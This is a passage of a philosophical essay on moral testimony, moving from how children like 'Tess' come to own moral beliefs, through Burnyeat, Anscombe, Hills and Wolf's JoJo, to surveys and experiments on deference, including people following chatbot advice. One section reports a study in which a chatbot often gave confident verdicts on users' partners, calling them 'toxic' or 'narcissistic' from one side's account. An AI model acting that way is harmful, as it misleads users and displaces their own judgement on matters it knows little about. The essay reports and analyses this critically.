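Four-year-old Tess is playing while her little brother struggles with his boots. Her father tells her, "You should help others." She believes him, goes over and tugs at a boot. Even pessimists about moral testimony don't think she should have suspended judgement until she had worked out for herself why people ought to help.

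Hills reports widespread agreement that children may trust moral testimony, and she demands independent thought only from adults. But in twenty years Tess will probably still believe that she should help others, and pessimists will then expect the belief to be her own. So pessimists need to explain why she may rely on her father's word now, when that stops being acceptable, and how she can make his belief her own.

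### What excuses a child

The simplest explanation is that Tess has no alternative to believing her father. Wittgenstein remarked in *On Certainty* that a child learns by believing the adult, and that doubt comes after belief. To doubt her father, Tess would need some idea of what could count against what he says, and she gets most such ideas from people like him.

This justifies a lot of trust at four, but a child loses this excuse gradually. At seven, Tess may see for herself that it is mean to leave a classmate out of a game, and still have no idea whether to report a friend who has stolen something. If inability excuses her, she should stop deferring on the first question years before she stops on the second. The excuse also covers many adults. Peter couldn't recognise subtle sexism, and the man with the poor cousin couldn't work out what generosity required. Hills accepts that some adults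 should defer for this reason, but the more moral questions are too hard for ordinary adults, the less deference her rule forbids.

A pessimist could say instead that trust is acceptable in children because they are still learning. Hills similarly suggests, in reply to Howell's worry about isolated beliefs, that trusting a reliable speaker might be a first step towards true and well-integrated judgements. But adults are often still learning too, so Eleanor could take the same first step when she asks about meat.

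Fileva's account of collective moral governance distinguishes children from adults most sharply. If a society expects every adult to help work out what is right, it can excuse children from this, just as it excuses them from voting. A clever sixteen-year-old may know more about politics than her uncle, but only he can vote. This explains why people treat children and adults so differently, though it doesn't explain how Tess gets from childhood to adulthood. That depends on her ability to judge, which she acquires gradually.

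### Why there are no moral prodigies

One philosopher thinks that dependence on what others tell us goes much deeper than childhood. Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, asks readers to take seriously the view that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. He doesn't claim to show that it is true. (He is not the Karen Jones who wrote about Peter.)

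Erich Jones's most interesting argument is about prodigies. Some children do mathematics or play the piano as well as highly trained adults, but no child has written anything like Kant's *Groundwork*, and adults don't go to ten-year-olds for moral advice. We would expect a few moral prodigies if people could discover moral truths by intuition, as they perhaps discover mathematical ones, but none if people can get justified moral beliefs only from others. Jones accepts that babies as young as six months appear to make moral judgements, but he doubts that this amounts to moral knowledge.

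The argument shows that children need something that takes years to acquire, but not that they must acquire it by being told. There are no ten-year-old prodigies in diplomacy or family medicine either, and nobody infers that diplomats learn everything they know by being told. Aristotle noticed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be good at geometry but not wise about how to act. He thought this was because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people come to know only through experience.

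Erich Jones's view does fit the obvious fact that someone with no philosophical training can know, because her mother told her, that it is wrong to kick dogs for fun. If she needed an argument to know this, most people would have no moral knowledge. But an optimist about moral testimony can accept the example without supposing that mothers are the only source of moral knowledge.

### "The that" and "the because"

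Aristotle expected the people at his ethics lectures to have been well brought up already. They needed, in his terms, "the that" before he could give them "the because". Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, takes this to be the difference between knowing or believing that something is so and understanding why. Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranked the man who knows everything himself above the man who accepts good advice, and both above the man who does neither. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant the quotation seriously, and that the man who accepts good advice is a promising student.

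On Burnyeat's reading, Tess has three stages to go through:

1. Her father tells her that helping others is good, and she believes him.
2. She helps people, with his guidance, until she comes to enjoy helping for its own sake. She then knows for herself that it is good, although she still can't say why.
3. She comes to understand why it is good. This requires practical wisdom, which also corrects her sense of which actions really are good.

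The second stage is Burnyeat's main contribution. In his example, someone who has practised sharing can say "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings with others" and mean something by it that a person who has only been told cannot, even if that person believes it. Pleasure makes the difference, because a just person enjoys a just action for its justice, so in learning to enjoy such actions properly she also learns what is valuable about them. Burnyeat therefore holds that a good upbringing gives a child knowledge as well as habits. Smith (1988) points out that one might have expected habituation to involve no knowledge, because it works on the irrational part of the soul.

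Most of what Tess learns in this way is about particular cases. Aristotle didn't think that neat rules could capture what is noble or just, and "you should help others" is a good example of why. Tess can't work out from it that her brother wants to do the second boot himself, or that a friend who is losing at cards doesn't want her to play his hand. Hills similarly says that acting well is partly know-how, such as knowing how to be kind rather than patronising. Tess's father can tell her not to be patronising, but she will probably learn what that means by noticing when she has annoyed people.

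The philosophers arguing about Eleanor mostly ask whether a person merely knows that something is wrong or also understands why. At eight, Tess may fit neither description well. Her father's instruction is no longer her reason for helping people, and she would think he had gone mad if he told her to stop. But if asked why people should help one another, she may say only that it's nice. She would fail several of Hills's tests for understanding, yet she isn't deferring to her father. If Burnyeat is right, a belief can become a person's own before she understands it.

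Burnyeat's account depends on Aristotle's assumption, which many people now would not make, that noble actions are pleasant by nature. He says that by doing what she is told is noble, the learner will "discover" that it is. But children can learn to enjoy all sorts of things. Tess's enjoyment can show her that helping is good, and not just that she has got used to it, only if she is responding to something about helping.

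### Anscombe on the right to be believed

Tess's father expects his four-year-old to believe him. In "Authority in Morals", the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked how anyone could have a right to expect this. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* sets out her puzzle. Somebody has to teach children about right and wrong, and if people must do something, they presumably have a right to do it. So parents have a right to be believed. But truth is what makes a belief correct, and parents are sometimes mistaken. It then seems both necessary and impossible for fallible people to have authority to teach morals.

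Anscombe considered several reasons for thinking that this is a special problem for morals, and rejected them. Children need to learn other things just as badly, including basic arithmetic and how to stay healthy. Teachers of other subjects make mistakes too. Anscombe also thought we exaggerate the effect of a bad upbringing when we imagine that a child with wicked teachers is lost, while a child with one bad maths teacher soon meets a better one. Even people whose parents taught them to despise what is good "know quite well how to cry out against injustice and lying and treachery".

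She then turned to a view she attributed to Kant, that a morality taken from someone else isn't a proper morality. She replied by comparing conscience with memory. I can't judge anything about the past without relying on my own memory to some extent, but only a fool would treat it as the last word. If I can't remember whether I went to a meeting in December, I check the minutes. In the same way, people have to rely on their own judgement of right and wrong to some extent, but they can still let others correct it.

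The comparison works well against someone who wants to rely on unaided judgement, but less well for Tess. The person who checks the minutes uses the many memories they already have to decide that the minutes are reliable, while Tess has far less to judge by.

Anscombe's other point, which fits Tess better, is that even an obedient person can hardly avoid "being one's own pilot", because doing what one is told involves interpreting it. Tess has to decide whether pulling off a boot that is halfway on counts as helping, and whether "others" includes the cat. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* concludes that believing a moral teacher is something a person does, well or badly, and remains responsible for. A student who adopts his professor's view because he thinks she knows better does it well, while one who hasn't done the reading and just goes along with her does it badly.

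This answers the complaint that a person who defers gives up responsibility, but not Howell's complaint about character. Gary was his own pilot too, since he had to interpret every answer Google Morals gave him. But the two accounts fit together because, for a child, interpreting is a kind of practice. Each time Tess works out what would count as helping, she gets a little better at noticing what people need.

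### Transmission and propagation

*Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission gives the pupil second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives her first-hand knowledge.

Tess's father can tell her to help in the same words whether he wants her to take his word for it or to see the reasons herself. If she asks why she should help and he answers "Because I say so", he is relying on transmission. If he says "Look, he's been trying for ages and he's nearly crying", he is pointing to what makes it right to help, and she may see it too. Coady wrote that when someone tells him he is about to do something immoral, he asks for reasons, not credentials. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (Hills, 2015) uses this remark to illustrate how adults treat moral testimony, but children often ask "why?" too.

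Parents rarely keep the two methods apart. Erich Jones quotes examples of typical remarks to toddlers given by Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher who writes about virtue, including "Don't do that, it hurts the cat, you mustn't be cruel". This remark contains an order, a fact about the cat and a moral verdict, and it helps teach the child what "cruel" means. A child who stops pulling the cat's tail may be obeying her mother, trusting her, or feeling sorry for the cat, and she probably couldn't say which.

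Propagation also has limits that depend on the child. Pointing out that her brother is nearly crying will show Tess a reason to help him only if she minds his being upset. She may also see a reason to help one person long before she sees a reason to help everyone the word "others" covers, including children she dislikes and people in countries she has never heard of. At five, Tess might know first-hand that she should help her brother, but have only her father's word that she should help a boy who bit her. She moves from second-hand to first-hand knowledge of the whole sentence bit by bit rather than at a particular age, and some adults never finish.

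Hills has also suggested that mature moral judgement may be a different kind of mental state from ordinary belief. Ordinary beliefs aim at knowledge, so they should respond to a reliable person's word. If moral judgements shouldn't, she argues, they must aim at something else, which she takes to be the exercise of moral understanding. She calls such states "uliefs". Tess would then begin with a belief that she should help others and end with a ulief. This seems needlessly complicated. Tess could rely on her father's word at four and on her own experience at fourteen, and the natural description is that she has kept the same belief and found better support for it. We could check this by asking whether she would give up the belief if her father did.

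### What children accept from authority

Experiments show that even young children do more than record what adults tell them about morals. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules*, Judith Smetana (1981) questioned 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five about pictures of moral offences, such as hitting, and breaches of convention at nursery school. The children judged the moral offences to be more serious, and were more likely to think that the breaches of convention would be all right if there were no rule against them.

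Weston and Turiel (1980), in *Act–Rule Relations*, told children aged five to eleven about schools with unusual policies, including one that let pupils hit each other. Most children of every age said that a school shouldn't allow hitting. Turiel later described a five-year-old boy who thought a school could let children take their clothes off, because the person in charge can decide that, but couldn't let them hit each other, because hitting hurts people.

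This is good evidence that by five, many children's belief that hitting is wrong no longer depends on whichever adult is in charge, but it doesn't show that they acquired the belief without testimony. Parents and teachers had probably told that boy hundreds of times not to hit people, and usually told him why. His answer is what we would expect if telling, explanation and the experience of being hit had all contributed to his belief. Hitting is also unusually easy to recognize as wrong, because the victim cries. Pupils might object less if a head teacher said they needn't help each other.

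Young children are also selective about whom they believe. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) had three- and four-year-olds listen to one person who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them incorrectly. Children who could tell which speaker had been wrong preferred to learn the names of new objects from the accurate one. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-olds already prefer a kind speaker's claims to a nasty one's, but that children only understand at about four that what a known liar says is false.

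These children were learning ordinary facts, however, and the first experiment depends on a check that is hard to make in ethics. A three-year-old who knows what a ball is can tell that someone is wrong to call it a shoe, but Tess can't detect a bad principle from her father in the same way. Preferring kind people might help her a little, because someone who treats others well may also judge better how to treat them. But it would mislead her if a man who was cruel to others was always kind to her.

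Moll (2020) argues that preschool children already understand what teaching is and how it differs from other ways of passing on knowledge. If so, Tess may take "You should help others" as a lesson about how people should behave, not just as an indirect request to deal with the boots.

### Telling, showing and explaining

Even then, she may not help anyone. In *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970), Bryan and Walbek let American primary-school children win prizes in a game and donate some to charity if they wished. Each child first watched another player, who either gave prizes away or kept them all, and who spoke in favour of either generosity or greed. The children gave more after watching a player who gave prizes away, but what the player said made little difference.

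The kind of telling seems to matter, though. In a similar experiment by Eisenberg-Berg and Geisheker in 1979, children aged about eight to ten heard different short speeches before they could donate. They gave more after a speech about how happy the money would make poor children, but a speech that only said people ought to give had no clear effect. In Hills's terms, the first speech was closer to propagation, because it directed the children's attention to the reason for giving.

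This evidence is limited, because both experiments measured only what children did with a few prizes after hearing a stranger speak for a minute or two. Tess's father has years, she loves him, and he can remind her every time she forgets. Children, like adults, may also believe they ought to give and still keep the prizes, so the results don't show that the plain speech taught nothing. They do suggest that a bare moral statement is a weak way to change behaviour, and that example and a vivid reason work better. Practice, which Aristotle thought so important, is the hardest to study in short experiments because it takes years.

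Examples have a drawback too, because a child has to work out what they are examples of. If Tess sees her father carry a neighbour's shopping, she might conclude that one should help people, or help old people, or be nice to people who can offer something in return. *The intersection of teacher modelling and student emulation in moral education* distinguishes mimicry, imitation and emulation, and notes that teachers can set an example unintentionally, or try to set one and have no effect. A few words may make the example clearer. If her father says, "She can't manage the stairs with those bags", Tess learns which feature of the situation he was responding to. So even if telling does little by itself, it can help a child learn the right thing from what she sees and does.

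### JoJo

Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes a child who learned something quite different by the same means. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and lets the boy watch what he does every day. JoJo adores his father and grows up to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death whenever he feels like it. Nobody forces him to, and when he thinks about whether this is the sort of person he wants to be, he decides that it is.

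Wolf argued that JoJo isn't fully responsible for what he does, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. His case also raises a problem about Tess. Like her, he believed his father, followed his example, practised what he had learned, came to enjoy it and even made the values his own. If Tess had been born in the palace, she would presumably have become like JoJo. So perhaps she doesn't know that she should help others, and was just lucky to have the father she did.

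An optimist can reply that a child may be lucky in her teachers and still know what they taught her. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard distinguishes luck in getting evidence from luck in being right, given that evidence. Someone who glances out of the window just as a thief runs past is lucky to see him, but she still knows that he ran past. Tess is lucky in the first way. Whether she is also lucky in the second depends on how easily her father could have told her something false. If he teaches her to help others because he has seen, over many years, what it is like for people to need help and not get it, he is a reliable source, and she can know what he knows. A child whose parents happen to have an accurate atlas can know where Peru is, even though children in other houses have atlases full of mistakes.

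But suppose he is only repeating what everyone in the town says, and would have recommended cruelty if the town had admired it. Then whether Tess's belief counts as knowledge depends on how the town came by its opinion. If everyone who passed it on had only heard it from someone else, it is hard to see how Tess could know it, even if it is true. This is a serious problem for a system that learns norms only from what people say. It is less serious for Tess, because people in the town have had plenty of chances to find out what happens when nobody helps.

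Erich Jones, by contrast, separates what justifies moral beliefs from what makes them reliable. He could therefore say that both children are justified in believing their fathers, but only Tess's father is reliable. This is fair to JoJo as a small boy, who did nothing wrong in trusting his parent. But it will disappoint anyone who hoped that justification would help people avoid becoming like him.

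The luck of upbringing gives a pessimist no particular reason to prefer independent judgement to testimony. If it casts doubt on the beliefs that people take from their parents, it also casts doubt on the judgement they later use to check those beliefs. A pessimist might say that this luck is why Tess should eventually think for herself, but she will do so with feelings and habits that her father helped to form. JoJo also thought for himself, and he approved of his values because he judged them by those same values. Understanding wouldn't have saved him either, since what his father had taught him contained nothing true to understand.

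The two lessons still differ in a way that doesn't depend on the children's own feelings. Balg (2023), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Education*, argues that disagreement among experts undermines the teaching of moral knowledge only when the claims being taught are themselves controversial, because people with different theories often agree about what to do. In a 2020 survey of specialists in normative ethics, 27 per cent favoured deontology, which centres on duties, 20 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and 17 per cent favoured virtue ethics. A follower of any of these theories can accept that people should help others, at least when it costs them little, and none is likely to agree with Jo the First. Michael Hand, in *Moral education and indoctrination*, argues that parents and teachers can pass on basic moral standards without indoctrinating children,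 because any society needs such standards to prevent conflict and keep people cooperating. That argument supports teaching Tess to help others but could hardly support teaching JoJo to torture people.

Tess can't follow arguments like these at four, but she can at twenty, and she will find that they support what her father told her. JoJo could hear them too, but whether they would affect him depends partly on what people like him are capable of, and Anscombe and Wolf would disagree about that. If even badly taught people recognise injustice, as Anscombe thought, JoJo would at least complain loudly if somebody flogged him for no reason, and he could start from there. Wolf stipulates that his upbringing has damaged him too badly for that. The children who said that no school should allow hitting give some support to Anscombe, but most of them had presumably grown up among adults who agreed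 with them.

The people JoJo has hurt are best placed to correct him. They can tell him what it is like in his prisons, as Nick told Chamberlain about going years without a boiled egg. But he would have to take their word for much of it, and his father has taught him to disregard what they say.

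## Experiments on how people take moral advice

Arguments about moral testimony usually start from the claim that people find it odd to take someone's word on a moral question. Philosophers have mostly based this claim on their own reactions, but Hyun met many people who didn't share those reactions. Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, presents his survey as the first attempt to test the claim.

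### Large paintings and immoral actions

Andow questioned 301 people online in October 2016. He assigned each of them at random to one of three subjects: whether a painting is large, whether an action is immoral, or whether a painting is beautiful. Participants had to suppose, for example, that a friend tells them a particular action is immoral. They then rated whether it would be legitimate to rely solely on the friend in forming an opinion, and whether they would know that the action was immoral if they did. They also answered both questions about relying on first-hand experience. These were the average ratings, on scales from −100 to 100:

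| | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate to rely on a friend | −1 | −32 | −48 |
| Legitimate to rely on experience | 47 | 31 | 56 |
| Would know from a friend | 47 | −22 | −38 |
| Would know from experience | 46 | 37 | 53 |

People thought they could learn a painting's size from a friend as well as from their own experience, but they didn't think the same about learning that an action was immoral. The difference in knowledge ratings between size and morality was about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and between size and beauty it was about 1.75. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large.

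The asymmetry therefore seems to be real, at least among these participants, and it extends to beauty, as Fletcher and Hills expected. More surprisingly, people denied that the hearer would *know*. Hills had complained that Eleanor lacked understanding, even if she had knowledge. Andow thinks his results challenge that kind of explanation, though he allows that participants may not have distinguished knowledge from understanding.

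The wording of the questions may also have lowered the moral ratings. The friend in the question has no record of good judgement, and the participant learns only that the action is immoral. This is like Fletcher's case of the friend who says only that her cousin did something immoral. A participant who answers that she wouldn't know may just want to hear what happened first, and an optimist has no objection to that.

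To find out why people gave these answers, Andow asked participants how often people disagree about the subject, lie about it, or pretend to be better judges of it than they are. He calculated that perceived disagreement could account for 36 per cent of the difference in legitimacy between morality and size, and perceived deception for 35 per cent. The two overlap, so we can't add them together. If this is right, part of the unease about moral testimony is ordinary caution about sources, as Sliwa suspected.

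But this explanation works only for legitimacy. Disagreement and deception accounted for about 6 and 5 per cent of the much larger difference in knowledge ratings, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The legitimacy ratings are also weaker evidence of an asymmetry. People rated moral opinions lower even when they came from first-hand experience, and the further drop for relying on a friend could have been due to chance. In an earlier survey about beauty, Andow found the opposite pattern: disagreement and deception mattered for knowledge but not for legitimacy. Disagreement and deception probably explain some of the unease, but it is hard to say how much.

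The survey did not support the idea that people distrust moral testimony because they doubt that there are moral facts. Participants in the moral group were more likely than those in the size group to say that one side in a dispute must be right, yet they still distrusted testimony. But Andow's examples made this difference between the groups likely, because the moral dispute was about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, while the size dispute was about whether the Empire State Building is large.

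### Whether Eleanor is being true to herself

Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested Mogensen's suggestion that moral deference seems problematic because it seems inauthentic. She recruited 451 people in the United States and gave each of them one of two versions of Eleanor's story. In one version, Eleanor takes her friend's word and becomes a vegetarian. In the other, she hears her friend's opinion but thinks the question through herself, reaches the same conclusion and becomes a vegetarian.

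Participants rated how they felt about Eleanor and whether she was being true to herself, both on five-point scales. Their feelings averaged 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought for herself. Their ratings of whether she was being true to herself averaged 2.50 and 3.82, respectively. Brick found that these authenticity ratings could account for most of the difference in feelings, which shrank from about 0.7 of a point to 0.2 when she controlled for them.

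In a second study, with 901 people and seven-point scales, Brick added a story in which Eleanor doesn't know how to cook meat well and a friend tells her it cooks best on a searing pan. Participants felt equally positive about Eleanor whether she took the friend's word or looked into the matter herself, averaging 4.94. On the moral question, their feelings averaged 4.11 if she deferred and 4.81 if she didn't. They thought deferring made her less true to herself on the cooking question too, but the average authenticity rating for deferring fell below the midpoint of the scale only on the moral question.

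These results fit poorly with an explanation based on disagreement. People also disagree about how to cook meat, yet participants didn't mind Eleanor deferring about it. Brick draws this conclusion only tentatively, since she tested one example of each kind.

People also disapproved much less strongly than the philosophical debate suggests, and the average participant reacted less strongly than Hills. A rating of 4 in the second study meant "neutral", so the average participant had no negative feelings about Eleanor when she deferred, though people liked her better when she thought for herself.

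Some of the difference may also have come from the stories. In the moral story, Eleanor asks her friend *rather than thinking further*, while in the cooking story she simply talks to a friend. Participants may have disliked her refusal to think, and might have felt differently about someone who accepted the answer and then looked for the reasons. They may also have been reacting to her conclusion. Feelings about deferring were 0.83 of a point lower in the moral story than in the cooking story, but the difference fell to 0.39 once Brick controlled for whether participants agreed with the friend.

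We also don't know whether participants disapprove because Eleanor seems inauthentic. They may instead say she isn't being true to herself because they dislike what she did.

Brick doesn't think her results settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists, because it is unclear what people mean by authenticity. They may think a person's moral sense is central to who she is. We would then need to know whether this is a good account of identity, and whether it gives people a reason to think for themselves. Or they may suspect Eleanor of posing, that is, passing off her friend's opinion as her own to impress people. Posing is easy to condemn, but people can defer to others without doing it.

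### Advice about the man on the bridge

Andow and Brick asked people what they thought of deference. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people advice and then recorded their moral judgments. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before saying what they thought was right, they read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

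ChatGPT had written the answers in December 2022, and its advice had sometimes been for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The experimenters used one answer of each kind. They either left in the sentences arguing for the advice or cut them, and they credited the answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". This made eight versions. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The percentages who thought it right to push the stranger were:

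| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice strongly affected people's answers, but its source and whether it included an argument had no statistically detectable effect. There was no group without advice. When the moral advisor gave no argument, 78 per cent of those advised to push said it was right to do so, compared with 19 per cent of those advised against it. So at least 59 per cent of people like these would have answered differently if they had read the opposite advice.

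If this was moral deference, it was fairly pure, because the story already contained the relevant facts. Participants knew nothing about the adviser's record, so they had far less reason to trust it than Peter had to trust his housemates.

Krügel and colleagues think that people find moral dilemmas stressful and accept any advice that gets them out of one. They suspect that people then find reasons for having accepted it. Among participants who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.79 versus 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6). But they found the same words more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79). The experimenters suggest that people couldn't justify their choice by ChatGPT's authority, so they told themselves that it had made a good point.

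This is possible, but the ratings come only from people who followed the advice. Someone who distrusts chatbots might follow one only when its advice seems especially plausible, which could also produce the higher ratings. The experimenters consider this unlikely because they assigned people to advisers at random. Random assignment made the groups similar overall, but the people who chose to follow each adviser may still have differed.

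People may still care about reasons. An argument may have told participants little that they hadn't already thought of, since the main considerations in this dilemma are obvious from the story: five people will die if nobody acts, and saving them means killing someone.

### Whether arguments help

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which arguments did matter. An AI system's unexplained recommendations influenced moral judgements less than the other kinds of pressure in the study, but when the system gave its reasoning, it influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did. Interviews suggested that participants had worked the arguments into their own thinking. This conflicts with what Krügel and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks differed or because people now regard chatbots differently. They collected their answers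 in May 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old.

Arguments from a language model can also lead people to reverse a moral judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two trolley dilemmas and then read a model's arguments for the opposite view. About 32 per cent reversed their judgement in the dilemma about diverting the trolley with a switch, and about 37 per cent did so in the footbridge dilemma. The paper notes that people usually give someone else's advice only 20 to 30 per cent of the weight in their own judgements. But that figure measures how far people move towards advice, not how many change sides, so the comparison doesn't tell us much. Some people may have reversed their judgement because they found the argument convincing, while others may just have given in.

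*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it didn't affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant. Trust in AI was unrelated to how much people were influenced. People with a stronger fear of making mistakes were more likely to follow either adviser, which fits the suggestion that advice attracts people because it relieves them of a difficult choice.

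The influence may not last. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, where robots swayed people's judgements as effectively as human advisers did. When people later heard different advice, they often moved back towards their original preferences. Lewis is troubled by lasting beliefs, not preferences that people drop when they hear new advice, so these experiments may show less deference than the percentages suggest.

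### Whom people would rather ask

People say they are reluctant to ask a machine for moral advice. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated how willing they would be to consider it. Their average answer was 2.38, where 3 meant "somewhat".

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, examined whether this reluctance survives reading the advice. They took dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions, and had the language model GPT-4 answer them as well. They divided 642 people into three groups:

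- One group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6 per cent preferred to get advice from a human expert.
- Another group read both answers and knew who had written each. Here 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's.
- The last group read both answers without knowing who had written them, and 46.3 per cent preferred Appiah's.

Knowing the source therefore makes some difference, but seeing the advice seems to make a larger one. But part of the first drop may come from a change in the question. The first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which advice would be more useful to the reader. Someone could prefer to ask a person and still find the machine's answer more useful. Useful advice can also be wrong, and the study had no independent way to tell which answers were right.

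In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an adviser's verdicts from its reasons. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. Suppose a woman who cares more about people than about achievement has to choose between her friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One chatbot tells her to go to the party because it will show Maya that she cares, and another tells her to go because it will be good for her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home, because caring for Maya also means not exhausting herself.

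When choosing which chatbot they would want to ask, participants picked the third kind 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. This suggests they weren't just looking for someone to confirm what they already thought. But Park and colleagues inferred which option a person's values favoured from the questionnaire rather than from what she would have chosen. Maya's friend might care a great deal about people and still want to stay at home, in which case the third chatbot would be telling her what she wanted to hear.

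The participants then considered using the chatbots for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. They refused all three chatbots in 12 per cent of choices about which one to consult, but in 38 per cent of choices about whether to let one act for them. Participants with the strongest preferences among the values in the dilemmas were also more likely to refuse advice.

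### Asking a chatbot "Am I wrong?"

Experiments can't show how often people ask for moral verdicts in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The team had one of Anthropic's language models rate the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

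One of their measures concerned users who hand their moral judgements over to the chatbot, which risks replacing their values with its own. In mild cases, a user sometimes asks for the chatbot's opinion but still makes up her own mind. In moderate cases, she regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person. In severe cases, she relies on it systematically and may say she trusts only its ethical guidance.

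In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70, or about 1 in 50 in total. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, almost 50,000 would be severe cases and almost 500,000 moderate ones. The rates would presumably be higher for conversations about personal matters alone, since about 40 per cent of all the conversations involved software development.

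In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked the chatbot for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong in an argument or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot often answered confidently, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected.

These users deferred to an adviser that had less information than they did. Philosophers usually imagine the opposite, such as a vet who says that angling is wrong and knows more about fish than the person who asks him. Someone who asks a chatbot about her boyfriend knows far more about him than it does, and she has given it only her side. Even an adviser with excellent moral judgement would be unreliable in the chatbot's position unless it asked a lot of questions first.

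The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted. They could have detected one only if the user said something revealing in the same conversation, so the result isn't very reassuring. When they checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

The measure is also based on one side of the philosophical debate. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless, as when children defer to their parents. But they hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so they count it as a risk when a chatbot replaces a user's moral judgement with its own, even if the advice is well meant. An optimist would first want to know whether the chatbot was right. If a user thinks it is fine to read his girlfriend's messages and a chatbot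 convinces him that it isn't, he becomes a better boyfriend, even if he also becomes less authentic.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted.

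### Disapproving of deference and deferring anyway

The two experiments asked different people different questions, which may explain why people thought less of Eleanor for taking a friend's word but let a stranger's verdict decide whether to push a man off a bridge. Andow asked about relying *solely* on a friend, and Eleanor declined to think. Participants in the bridge experiment had read the story and may have been torn. If someone is almost equally inclined towards two answers, a single opinion can tip the balance without her relying on it entirely.

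The bridge participants also had very little at stake. They earned $1.25 for about five minutes of work, and no one's life depended on their answers. The results don't show that most of them would push a real man off a bridge because a chatbot told them to, or that they would take a friend's word on a moral question if it meant giving up meat.

People may also not notice when they are deferring. If Krügel and colleagues are right about rationalisation, someone who follows a verdict may believe that its merits persuaded her. She could then sincerely disapprove of deference while deferring herself. An experiment could test this by giving people a verdict, asking whether it influenced them, and then asking what they think of Eleanor.

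Surveys of attitudes can weaken an argument that starts from how deference seems to people, though they can't show that deference is wrong, because most people could be mistaken about that. If the unease comes largely from beliefs about disagreement and dishonesty, it isn't evidence of a problem specific to morality. If most people are close to neutral about Eleanor, an optimist has less unease to explain away.

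The fact that people follow advice doesn't show that they are justified in doing so, either, and the bridge experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are. If the dilemma has a right answer, then whichever it is, some groups were advised to give the wrong one, and at least 70 per cent of the people in each of those groups gave it. Some would have given that answer anyway, but many wouldn't, and none had any evidence that the adviser was reliable.

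This suggests that many people won't look for evidence that an adviser is reliable before they accept an answer. It is no objection to Enoch's trust in Alon, which rests on years of experience. Even if there is nothing wrong with trusting a reliable person, Fileva's presumption against moral deference might be useful because it would give people a reason to stop and ask who is advising them. But if the bridge participants shared the attitudes that Andow and Brick measured, their disapproval of deference did little to make them more cautious.

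## A program that learns norms from what people tell it

People might tell a household robot that it should help others, that it shouldn't repeat private remarks to guests, and that nobody wears shoes indoors. Olson's computer science dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), describes how a program could learn from such statements. He developed some of the theory with his adviser, Kenneth Forbus.

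A program told "You should help others" could record that the speaker thinks people should help others. It could also adopt the norm to guide its own behaviour. Olson treats these as separate steps with separate rules. Optimists and pessimists can both accept the first step, just as neither would object if Anna merely concluded that her neighbour believes in helping people. Knowing what people believe is useful because it helps a robot predict what they will do and avoid annoying them.

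### Beliefs about what people believe

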